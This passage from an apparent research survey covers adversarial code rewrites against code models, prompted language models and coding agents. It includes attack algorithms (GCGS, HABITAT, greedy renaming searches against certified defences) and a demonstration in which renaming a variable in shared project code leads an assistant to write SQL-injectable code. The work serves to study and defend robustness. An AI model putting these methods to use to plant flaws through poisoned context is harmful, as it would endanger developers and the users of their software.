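An attacker could adapt a greedy search to ENBECOME with little change. They would run the defence on their own copy of the model and score each new name by how many of the 100 edited copies still get the correct label. The search would keep a name that lowers the count from 80 to 70, even though the result of the vote stays the same. It would also favour names that still mislead the model after a few random edits. ALERT averaged 1,080 queries per function on Devign in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. At 0.724 seconds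 per vote, that many queries would take about 13 minutes, which is practical for someone who wants to hide one flaw. It is not known whether such a search would succeed.

### What a renaming certificate leaves uncovered

A valid renaming certificate doesn't cover structural rewrites, even those that count as a change of size zero because they change no identifier, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. However, in defect detection, ENBECOME reduced the success rate of CODA, which changes structure as well as names, from 44.39% to 11.70%. This is evidence that ENBECOME's edits disrupt CODA's attacks in practice, perhaps because much of CODA's success depends on renaming.

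A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model can certify its wrong answer on an adversarial example, which guarantees that further small changes won't correct it. Han and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by checking each vote against the true label before they calculate a radius, but a company scanning new code doesn't have that label. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

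Generation tasks need a different method because ENBECOME counts votes for a fixed set of labels, and 100 edited copies of a function may produce 100 differently worded summaries, with no majority. The defender would first need a rule for which outputs count as the same answer. For generated code, the defender could group programs by their test results, although programs in the same group could still behave differently on other inputs.

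## Large language models that answer in a single turn

Most of the attacks described so far rely on the probability that a fine-tuned classifier gives to each label. A prompted language model returns text instead, so the experimenter has to find a label in the text or run the code it contains. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 without probabilities because Anthropic's interface did not return them at the time.

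An attacker can estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly, but this takes many queries. Suppose a model answers correctly in 80% of runs on the original code and in 70% after a variable is renamed. With ten runs of each version, each estimate has a standard error of at least 13 percentage points, so the attacker would often miss the difference. A hundred runs of each would reduce the error to between four and five points, but testing a single name would then take 200 queries.

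The prompt combines text from several sources. A developer writes the request, a coding assistant adds code from the project, and an attacker may control only part of that code. A prompt injection adds text that the model treats as an instruction, whereas a semantics-preserving attack changes only how the code is written. Defenders can also reword the prompt, which doesn't require retraining the model.

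Without fine-tuning, a model may also be too inaccurate for an attack on it to be informative. Štorek and colleagues prompted three open models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, to detect defects and clones. Even after extensive work on the prompts, the models were right only 45% to 53% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The researchers therefore attacked fine-tuned classifiers on these two tasks and used prompted models only for code generation.

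### Transfer from older models

An attacker can avoid querying the language model at all by preparing the rewrites on an older one. Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, do this with a method called HABITAT, which inserts code into Python programs:

1. Find places where an insertion would not break the syntax. Hide each place in turn and measure how far the older model's embedding of the program moves. Keep the places with the largest effect.
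2. At each place, choose one of six insertions: code under `if False`, a loop under `while False`, an unused variable, an uncalled function, a comment, or `print("")`.
3. Record which insertions worked, and reuse these records when attacking other programs and models.

The second step treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each insertion *a* gets the score

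*Q*(*a*) + *α*√(2 ln *t* / *N*(*a*))

where *Q*(*a*) is its average reward so far, *N*(*a*) is how often HABITAT has tried it, *t* is the total number of trials and *α* sets how much to explore. Suppose that after 100 trials, an unused variable averages 0.6 over 60 trials and an uncalled function averages 0.5 over 10. With *α* = 1, their scores are 0.99 and 1.46, so HABITAT tries the function next, because its true payoff is less certain.

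Li and Tang report success rates of up to 64% against code language models. HABITAT searches for rewrites on the older models and needs no feedback from the target, so the rate doesn't come from making hundreds of attempts on the target. The 64% maximum does depend on how accurate the target was before the attack. One of the six insertions also changes what the program does, since `print("")` outputs an empty line. The paper discusses code language models from 2021 to 2024, such as Codex and DeepSeek-Coder, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

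In the more recent code-search attack described earlier, names chosen with CodeT5+ made GPT-5.4-mini less accurate. Attacks can therefore transfer to recent language models, at least when the model has to choose between pieces of code and the attacker can make a wrong one resemble the request.

### Renaming code in an assistant's context

An attacker can target code generation by changing code outside the function that the model writes, because coding assistants add nearby code to the prompt so that the new code fits the project. Štorek and colleagues intercepted the network traffic of seven assistants and found that all added code automatically, some of it from other files or even other projects. None let developers see or limit the code it added.

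Their attack assumes a malicious developer who can commit code to a shared project and knows which assistant a colleague uses. In their demonstration, the attacker renamed a global variable in a Django web application from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`. When the colleague asked GitHub Copilot to write a search page, Copilot produced code that put the user's text straight into a database query. This allows SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into the search box. With the old name, Copilot had used Django's safe functions. The result held across repeated sessions, with Copilot running at a temperature of 0.1, which allows very little randomness.

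The attacker has to predict the colleague's request well enough to test names in advance, and a differently worded request might not trigger the flaw. Even so, the renamed code can be unrelated to the request. In another example, the prompt contained a function that writes text to a temporary file, and the attacker renamed its parameter from `results` to `adapter_mode`. GPT-4.1 then wrote a different check for whether a web address belongs to a trusted domain:

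```python
# Before the renaming
netloc == domain or netloc.endswith('.' + domain)
# After the renaming
hostname.lower().endswith(domain.lower())
```

The second check has no dot before the domain, so it accepts `attackerswebsiteexample.com` as part of `example.com`. The renaming preserves the function's behaviour, but the documentation still calls the parameter `results`. Part of the effect may come from this mismatch.

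### How GCGS combines renamings

To find such names, Štorek and colleagues use an algorithm called Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS). A Cayley graph shows how a set of basic operations combine. Here each point is a version of the program and each line is one renaming, or the reversal of one. The search has two phases:

1. Pick a random sample of renamings. Apply each one to the original program by itself, query the model, and record its confidence. Stop if one succeeds.
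2. Sort the renamings from lowest confidence to highest. Apply them one after another in that order, skip any that reuse an identifier or a name, and query the model after each step.

If both phases fail, GCGS keeps the old records, draws a new sample and starts again until it runs out of queries. For generated code, "confidence" is the sum of the log probabilities of the generated tokens.

The greedy search described earlier retests every candidate in the partly renamed program. GCGS avoids those queries by assuming that renamings that each lower the model's confidence will lower it further when combined. Štorek and colleagues report that this holds on average, but it can fail in a particular program. In the earlier example with `len` and `buf`, the best single renaming is `len` to `size`, which lowers the score to 0.70. GCGS applies it first, then adds the best renaming for `buf`, which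 is `tmp`, and the score rises to 0.71. If the first random sample leaves out `size`, GCGS renames `len` to `count` and `buf` to `tmp`, and succeeds with a score of 0.45.

### What the 83.09% average contains

Štorek and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 83.09% over five tasks and eleven models. They attacked eight prompted models on three generation tasks and three fine-tuned classifiers on the other two tasks. Two of the generation tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are sets of short Python problems with thorough tests, and the prompt for each problem also contained three solved problems as context. The third, CWEval, tests whether generated code is secure as well as correct.

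| Task | Models attacked | Average success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Six prompted | 83.5% | 33.8% and 100% |
| MBPP+ | Six prompted | 93.0% | 66.4% and 99.9% |
| CWEval | Six prompted | 55.1% | 37.5% and 75.0% |
| Defect detection | Three fine-tuned | 98.1% | 97.2% and 99.9% |
| Clone detection | Three fine-tuned | 77.7% | 69.0% and 83.2% |

The table includes each model once per task, using the more successful version of the attack. The average success rate is then 79.9% overall and 77.2% for the prompted models alone. The published 83.09% is the mean of all 38 rates in the results, which include most of the models twice on some tasks, once for each version of the attack.

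One of the two versions of the attack used for code generation guides its search with token probabilities. The other tries only single renamings, and a revised version of the paper calls it an unguided search. Trying many random names was enough to break most solutions, and guidance added little. Averaged over four open models from 2023 and 2024, it raised the success rate from 91.0% to 93.7% on HumanEval+ and from 97.6% to 98.3% on MBPP+.

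Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, from October 2024, was tested only with the unguided search, which succeeded on 92.00% of the HumanEval+ problems the model had solved and 98.42% of the MBPP+ ones. The attack averaged 145 queries on HumanEval+. If a model fails on 1% of random renamings, independently of each other, 145 tries produce at least one failure 77% of the time. The attack could therefore succeed this often even if Claude handles the great majority of renamings correctly.

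Some failures may come from random variation in Claude's output rather than from renaming. Štorek and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but Anthropic warns that this does not make its models fully deterministic. Sending the unchanged prompt 145 times would show how many problems Claude fails without any renaming.

Other failures may depend on what the tests expect. In one case, Claude had to write a function that differentiates a polynomial given as a list of coefficients. After the attack, its code failed only on lists with a single element, for which it returned `[0]`. The derivative of a constant is zero, and the examples in the problem don't show how to represent this, so a reasonable programmer might have returned the same thing.

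GPT-4o was more resistant, with attack success rates of 33.81% on HumanEval+ and 66.43% on MBPP+. Its robust accuracy on HumanEval+ was about 56%, compared with 6% for Claude. But Štorek and colleagues had to limit the attack on GPT-4o considerably because of the cost of queries. In the revised version, they also tested GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and the attack success rates were 76.40% on HumanEval+ and 45.27% on MBPP+. This test used only 15 problems from each set, so it can't show whether the newer model is more robust.

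The CWEval results are the most relevant to security. An attack succeeded if the model's code still passed the functional tests but failed a security test. The attacks triggered 11 kinds of weakness but needed 2,129 to 5,322 queries on average. The sample was also small. The models' scores before the attack are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 problems, so the 75% success rate against DeepSeek Coder is probably six out of eight.

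### Fine-tuning and prompt changes as defences

Štorek and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning doesn't stop GCGS. They added its output to the training data for defect detection, then ran the attack again on the retrained models. The success rate rose from 93.18% to 99.35% on CodeBERT and from 94.11% to 99.93% on GraphCodeBERT. On CodeT5+, it fell from 97.76% to 87.42%, and the attack needed two and a half times as many queries.

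This result covers only three small classifiers that were right about 62% of the time before retraining, so many of the successful attacks may have flipped predictions that were correct only by luck. The experiment doesn't show whether adversarial fine-tuning would help a large prompted model.

Replacing all names with placeholders is less practical for code generation than for detection, because the new code has to use the project's real names. Štorek and colleagues also expect placeholders to make the output worse. A company could instead scan the generated code for flaws, which works whether or not anyone has tampered with the context. However, Štorek and colleagues warn that scanners raise many false alarms and miss flaws that depend on what the application is supposed to allow, such as wrong permissions.

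Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining. In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) tested three prompt changes on models that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment. All three were meant to direct the model's attention to the right lines. One repeated the relevant lines next to the comment, another moved the comment into the code, and the third asked the model to reason step by step. Each helped only marginally. A prompt that warns about misleading names or structure might do better or worse.

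### Revising code after a review

The experiments by Pirouzkhah and colleagues also show how language models respond to rewrites chosen in advance rather than found by search. They took 2,032 Java methods from GitHub, each with a reviewer's comment and the developer's correction. A comment might say that a variable could be null and ask for a check. The researchers then applied nine rewrites, one at a time, wherever each was possible. These included swapping the branches of an `if` statement, wrapping the method in a `try` block and shuffling the variable names.

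The table shows each model's largest loss under any one of the nine rewrites, as a share of the methods it had originally revised correctly. The last column covers only the 464 methods that all five models had revised correctly.

| Model | Largest loss, own methods | Largest loss, shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, fine-tuned | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 45.3% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.7% | 24.5% |
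| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.1% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.0% | 33.3% |

The newest of these models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, date from December 2024. Rewrites that reorganised existing logic or changed how values pass between variables did the most damage, while inserting dead code did less. Rewrites close to the lines the reviewer had commented on were also more likely to cause a failure.

These losses probably overstate how often a rewrite makes the revision wrong. An output counted as correct only if it exactly matched the developer's version with the same rewrite applied. If a model added the requested null check but also removed a useless `try` block, it failed. Pirouzkhah and colleagues argue that undoing the rewrite suggests reliance on memorised patterns, but many developers would welcome the cleaner code. The researchers therefore also use a measure that accepts extra edits as long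 as the required ones are present.

The study's selection of methods adds to the problem, because a method counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts on the original was correct. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing this test, and if it passes, it still has a 35% chance of failing ten new attempts on the same code. Rerunning the original methods would show how much of the loss comes from this effect. Reporting the worst of nine rewrites inflates the reported loss further.

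One rewrite declares a second variable with the same initializer as the first and uses the new variable from then on. This does not always preserve semantics. If the original line is `int x = scanner.nextInt();`, the rewritten program reads two numbers instead of one and continues with the second.

### Reworded tasks and translated code

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) tests prompts that contain only an English description of the task, with no code to rewrite. The method replaces up to five words with words that have similar embeddings, sorts the new descriptions by their distance from the original, and tries the closest first. It stops when the model writes a program that behaves differently from the one it wrote for the original description. ReCode counts the problems solved on every variant, whereas this method measures how far the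 wording can move before the program's behavior changes.

The test used 900 Java tasks and four models from 2021 to 2023: Codex, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 7B and Gemini Pro 1.0. On average, it took two or three changed words in the task description, and about 14 or 15 queries, to change the generated program. Gemini Pro ranked as the most robust, but it was clearly ahead of all the other models on only one of the ten distance measures. When a task needed a more complicated program, less rewording was enough to change the output.

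Many of the new descriptions don't mean the same as the old ones. One asks for a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character", where the original referred to a character in a text, so a different program may be a sensible response. The model's randomness could also end the search early. If a model writes a different program in 7% of runs regardless of the wording, the search stops after about 14 queries on average. Paul and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording, including mistakes a user might make, so their result isn't evidence about equivalent code.

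There is even less evidence about how equivalent rewrites affect translation between programming languages. Wu and colleagues report that language models can both remove and introduce vulnerabilities when they translate code, and that the outcome depends heavily on the pair of languages. Their finding concerns the security of the translated program, not whether renaming variables in the source makes the translation wrong. Translation would be a good task for testing this because an equivalent rewrite doesn't change the correct behaviour. The experimenter can therefore run the translations of both versions on the same tests, without having to compare wording as in summarization.

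### Model size and the choice of rewrite

Comparisons between models of the same family offer only slight evidence that larger models resist these attacks better, as they might if they have learned more about what code does. When GCGS succeeded on HumanEval+, it had renamed an average of 2.27 identifiers for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and 2.60 for the 33B version, and 1.78 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and 2.39 for the 32B version. On MBPP+, it again renamed slightly more identifiers for the larger DeepSeek model, but fewer for the larger Qwen model. On CWEval, size made almost no difference. These averages also leave out the problems on which the attack failed, which would be more numerous for a more robust model.

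In code revision, model size does not predict the losses. T5-small is by far the smallest of the five models and DeepSeek V3 the largest, yet both lost up to 33.3% on the shared methods. Llama 3.3 70B looks much more robust than LLaMA-7B when each is tested on the methods it could revise, but their largest losses on the shared methods are identical. The difference between the two models when tested on separate sets of methods probably reflects which methods each could revise as well as how robust each is.

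Alternatively, larger models may fail just as often, but on different rewrites. Li and Tang found that older models differ in which places in a program most affect their predictions, which supports this possibility. However, names that GCGS learned by attacking GraphCodeBERT worked on CodeBERT in 97.90% of cases, about as often as names learned on CodeBERT itself. This shows that the two models share some weakness, but GCGS already succeeded in 93.18% of cases without any learned names, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

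The statistical model that Pirouzkhah and colleagues fitted to their results can't settle the matter either, because it has a baseline for each language model and each type of rewrite but no term for combinations of the two. It therefore assumes that a rewrite that is hard for one model is equally hard for the others, relative to their baselines. To test that assumption, researchers would need to give several sizes of one model family the same programs and the same fixed set of rewrites, and run each version several times. Size would be the better explanation if the larger models made fewer errors on every rewrite, but if they did better on renaming and worse on reordered statements, an attacker could switch to reordering.

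## Coding agents on rewritten repositories

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Unlike a single-turn model, which must work with the code in its prompt, an agent chooses what to read. It takes an action, such as searching for a word or running a test, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Renaming a variable has no effect on an agent that never opens the file. If a misleading name leads to a mistake, a failing test may reveal it. An agent that notices odd code can also restore an earlier version of the file.

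Because a coding agent searches the repository and reads files as it works, rewrites can also make it fail in new ways. Splitting the string `"connection refused"` into `"connection re" + "fused"` doesn't change the program's output, but an agent that searches for the phrase no longer finds it. An unused string containing the phrase can send the agent to the wrong file. Reading inserted code also uses tokens, so an agent with a fixed token limit may run out before it finishes.

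### Early experiments

The results of the first experiments ranged from a large drop in success rate to no measurable loss. *RepoMirage* (2026) uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a real issue in a Python project and pass tests. *RepoMirage* reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 52 of 158 tasks (32.91%) before they were rewritten and 12 (7.59%) after. Some of the changes affected the prompts, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from rewriting code.

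Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 16 Python security challenges. The agents had to recover hidden text from each program. They succeeded in 98.0% of runs on the original programs and 97.3% after random renaming. Inserting just one of loops, conditionals, functions or comments left the rate between 88.5% and 97.0%. Inserting all four cut it to 64.0%, compared with about 82% if the separate effects had multiplied, and nearly doubled the number of tool calls. About 98% of all failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit and 1.1% from wrong answers, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with a higher limit.

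*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 25 Java tasks. The rewrites renamed about 900 identifiers per task, and some also changed control flow and the order of methods. Over ten runs per version, average scores changed by −0.3 to +2.6 points, and no change was significant in a paired test. But the score was the share of tests passed, and most tasks had 100 to 400 tests, so a patch that compiles but doesn't fix the bug can still score highly. This measure could therefore miss a real drop in performance.

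### Random rewrites and paired runs

In August 2026, Mahmud and colleagues published a larger experiment that counted only complete fixes. They used 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the harder SWE-bench Pro, all of which Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved at least once. Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted the issues in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching and editing and can delegate work to subagents.

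A program generated the rewrites at random, without feedback from the agents. For each variant, it chose three of the 14 test-validated transformations described earlier and applied them to about 70% of the eligible places in the files it selected. Some transformations insert decoys, such as an unused string containing a word the agent might search for.

For each issue, Mahmud and colleagues compared 20 runs on the original repository with 20 runs on rewritten versions, using the same model and scaffold. These paired runs correct for lucky successes during selection. The full experiment took 17,280 runs.

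Each of the 20 rewritten runs used a different variant. This may look careless, since a single run says little about any one variant, but it is the most efficient way to estimate the average. If *R* runs are divided among variants with *K* runs each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(*Kσ*² + *ν*) / *R*

Here *σ*² measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between variants, and *ν* is the average random variation between runs on the same variant. With *R* fixed, the variance is lowest at *K* = 1. For example, suppose the agent always solves half of the variants and solves the other half in 60% of runs. The standard error is 8.9 percentage points with 20 variants run once each, but 12.6 with four variants run five times each, because one unusually hard variant then affects five results.

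### Small average losses and higher costs

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Originals solved, average | Loss, average of four models | Largest loss for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.34 points | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 points | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 points | 6.7 (Opus) |
| Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 points | 4.2 (Kimi) |

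The average loss over all 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark was about 2.2 points. The success rate fell in 13 of them, and six of these falls were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant fall on average, so the overall effect is probably real. However, the confidence intervals cover only random variation between runs on these 54 issues, so they don't show how large the loss would be on other issues.

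Mahmud and colleagues found that the ranking of models by robustness changed between scaffolds. On Verified, for instance, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with OpenCode. They conclude that robustness depends on the model, scaffold and task together. But ten of the 16 results are compatible with no loss, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

Token use rose more consistently than failures. The token figures cover only successful runs, so long failed attempts don't inflate them. On Verified, the agents' token use rose in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. The number of steps on Verified rose by at most 9.9%, so part of the extra token use came from processing more text at each step.

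Opus with mini-SWE agent was an exception. On Verified, it took fewer steps on the rewritten version of every issue, 19.8% fewer on average, but wrote more than twice as much per step. On Pro, it took only 1.3% fewer steps. Such a uniform change on only one benchmark might come from a difference in how the two sets of runs were carried out rather than from the rewriting.

### Losses concentrated in a few issues

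Three issues account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point loss for Opus on Pro. The other 23 lost about 2.5 points on average. The largest loss, 50 points, was on an issue from element-web. This is puzzling because element-web is written mainly in TypeScript and the rewrites apply only to Python files, so the agent probably didn't need to change any rewritten code. Without this issue, the average loss would be about 5.0 points.

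With 20 runs on each side, a change on a single issue can be significant only if it is roughly 25 points or more. Of the 432 combinations of issue, model and scaffold, 14 were significant, and not all of these were losses. MiniMax with OpenCode did 55 points better after the rewrite on an issue from seaborn, a plotting library. These results can't reliably identify which issues are vulnerable, but losses outnumbered gains by 144 to 79, which supports a small average effect.

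Mahmud and colleagues also read the records of 20 runs. They chose many of these because something unusual had happened, so the following examples show what can go wrong, not how often:

- Opus searched for a word from the issue description and found several decoy strings that contained it.
- Opus noticed rewritten code in another project and simplified it as part of its fix. Every extra edit is another chance to break something.
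- Kimi saw a test fail, blamed a string that the rewrite had split, and submitted an incorrect fix without investigating further.
- MiniMax looked through the commit history, found that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before fixing the issue.

When an agent reverts a rewrite, the experiment can no longer measure the rewrite's effect. Agents did this often enough in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues adjusted two of the program's settings to make the rewrites less noticeable. An attacker who controls a repository could prevent reverts more simply by publishing the code without its history. The measured losses may therefore be smaller than in a repository with no clean version to restore.

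### Rewrites mined from real commits

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues found much larger losses in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (October 2026). They propose rewriting as a defence, so in their experiment the agent is an attacker searching a program for vulnerabilities, and the software's owner rewrites the code to slow it down.

The idea came from comparing neighbouring commits of the same project. In Mongoose, a networking library, an agent found a vulnerability in one version but missed it in the next, where a developer had moved the code that copies and sends data into a separate function. Zhu and colleagues started from versions on which the agent had succeeded, so chance alone would produce some failures on the neighbours. To test the effect directly, they collected common changes from real projects and applied them to other programs:

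1. They selected 2,047 C and C++ commits from a public collection, leaving out duplicates and very small changes.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described up to three changes in each commit in general terms, such as moving repeated clean-up code into a shared function.
3. They grouped these descriptions into 48 patterns and kept the 21 most common.
4. The same model applied a pattern to a whole program, following a short instruction and an example.
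5. They rebuilt the program, ran its tests and replayed an input known to trigger the vulnerability. If anything failed, the model received the errors and tried again.

Replaying the crash confirms that the vulnerability is still there, but not that it is as easy to trigger. Suppose ten kinds of input crash the original program and a new check blocks nine of them. The known input may still work, but the agent has fewer ways to succeed. This could happen with patterns that add checks before memory operations or replace fixed-size buffers with containers that can grow. Two of the three most effective patterns change how the program manages memory. A smaller set of crashing inputs can't explain every loss, though, because moving shared code into one function also caused a large loss and should not change which inputs trigger the crash.

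### Effects on finding vulnerabilities

The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent received the code without a description of the flaw and had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. It had a limit of $2 or 100 steps.

| Model and scaffold | Original code | Rewritten code, average of 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|
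| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |

These figures probably come from a small number of programs. Zhu and colleagues describe a selection of 186 tasks, but they measured the size of each rewrite on only 17 or 18 samples, and the original success rates are fractions that ten or twenty tasks with three runs each would produce. Repeating the tasks up to nine times hardly changed the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Those repeats can't show whether the gap would be similar on other programs.

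Some rewrites made the vulnerability easier to find. Adding locks around shared data raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7% and Opus 5's from 26.7% to 30.0%, but more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's, to 30.0%. Three other patterns raised GLM-5.3's rate from 10.0% to between 13.3% and 16.7%. With about 30 runs per pattern, a gain of 3.3 points is one extra success. Real gains are still plausible, because the model that applied the patterns wasn't given the vulnerability's location and could make it more visible by accident.

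Combining patterns strengthened the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate averaged 34.4% when three patterns were used separately, but fell to 20.0% when they were used together. Raising the budget helped only partly. With up to $8 per task, the success rate under six of the strongest patterns levelled off at about 42%, compared with 63.3% on the original code. In 80% of the failures that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent stopped with an input that didn't trigger the vulnerability, and in the other 20% it ran out of budget. Honarvar and colleagues, by contrast, found that budget limits caused nearly all failures.

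### Mined and synthetic rewrites compared

Zhu and colleagues also tested six simpler rewrites of the kind used in earlier research. These reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 49.7% on average, compared with 36.8% for the mined patterns. The separate results give a different impression:

| Rewrite | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Reformatting | 66.7% |
| `if-else` to `switch` | 65.0% |
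| Removing comments | 58.3% |
| Inserting dead code | 53.3% |
| Mined patterns, average | 36.8% |
| Loops to recursion | 31.6% |
| Renaming identifiers | 23.3% |

Renaming hurt this agent more than any of the 21 mined patterns did. The synthetic average is higher because it includes edits such as reformatting, which are unlikely to hide a vulnerability.

The mined patterns' main advantage is that they are harder to undo. In another test, the agent could first rewrite the code to make the vulnerability easier to find. When it knew which rewrite the defender had used, it regained an average of 25.9 points on synthetic rewrites but only 3.5 on mined ones. This fits Zhu and colleagues' view that ordinary development leaves few traces for the agent to recognise. The gap could also arise if some patterns block inputs that used to crash the target, because undoing such a change in the agent's own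 copy doesn't make the real target any easier to crash.

### Why the losses differ so much

| | Mahmud and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a described issue | Find and trigger an undescribed vulnerability |
| Code rewritten | Python | C and C++ |
| Selection | Issues Opus 4.5 had solved | Tasks GPT-5.6 Sol had solved within 20 minutes |
| Author of the rewrites | A program with fixed rules | A language model following a mined pattern |
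| Size of the rewrites | Three rules applied in many places | Medians of 154 to 7,215 changed lines, depending on the pattern |
| Largest average loss for one agent | 6.7 points | 26.5 points |

The difference in results seems to depend more on the kind of rewrite than on the task. The four mildest synthetic rewrites in Zhu and colleagues' experiment reduced success by an average of only 2.5 points, close to the 2.2 in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment. Mahmud and colleagues rename only some local variables, usually to synonyms, and make local changes to control flow, whereas many of the mined patterns reorganise how functions and data fit together. The task may also contribute, because an issue description gives the agent words to search for, while an agent looking for an unknown flaw has to work out how distant parts of a program interact.

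The amount of changed code doesn't explain the difference. The most effective mined pattern, which makes C++ objects release their memory automatically, changed a median of 368 lines. Renaming functions while keeping the old names as aliases changed 7,215 lines and was less effective. As with AdvCodeGen, some of the effect might come from a style that the language model's edits share.

Both experiments may overstate the harm of rewriting because they selected tasks that a strong agent had solved in their original form. A program may have been easy partly because of how its code happened to be written, so almost any rewrite would be harder. Repeating runs on the original can't correct this, because the advantage belongs to that version of the code. Familiarity with the original code from training could have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues also applied four of their patterns in reverse,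 for instance by copying shared code back into each place that used it. On four tasks, all four reversed patterns lowered the success rate, from 50.0% to between 0% and 33.3%. If a pattern made code harder to analyse, reversing it might be expected to make the code easier, so the harm in both directions suggests that the original versions were unusually easy for the agent. Researchers could test this by selecting some tasks that the agent solves in a rewritten version, then measuring whether it does worse on the original.

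### Random rewriting as a lower bound

Mahmud and colleagues' claim, mentioned earlier, that a guided attacker could do at least as much harm as random rewriting rests on a simple inequality. If *p*(*V*) is the agent's chance of solving variant *V*, then

min *p*(*V*) ≤ average of *p*(*V*)

An attacker who can't find the worst variant can still choose one at random.

This bound applies to the true average loss, which may differ from the published estimate. The 6.7-point loss is the largest of 16 noisy estimates, so the true loss for that combination is probably smaller. The attacker must also be able to produce the same variants. The program that made them used the issue description and the list of files changed by the correct fix, and someone who rewrites a repository before the issue is reported has neither.

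The experiment also can't show how much an attacker would gain by searching for variants that make the agent fail. Suppose an agent solves 90% of an issue's variants when it tries each one once. It may have a 90% chance on every variant, in which case a search can't improve on random rewriting. Or it may always fail on one variant in ten, in which case an attacker who finds one of these can stop the agent completely. Both cases produce the same pattern of results with one run per variant. Running the failed variants again would distinguish the two cases.

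A guided search would be expensive because each query is a complete agent run. Drăgoi's 1,960 runs cost about $1,200, or 61 cents each. At that price, the 1,505 queries that Strike averaged against CodeBERT would cost about $920 for one issue with a single run per candidate. Comparing candidates reliably would take many runs of each. Drăgoi leaves the search for worst-case rewrites to future work and suggests testing parts of an agent separately, such as the stage in which it explores the repository. An attacker could do the same by checking only whether the agent's first few searches still lead to the right file.
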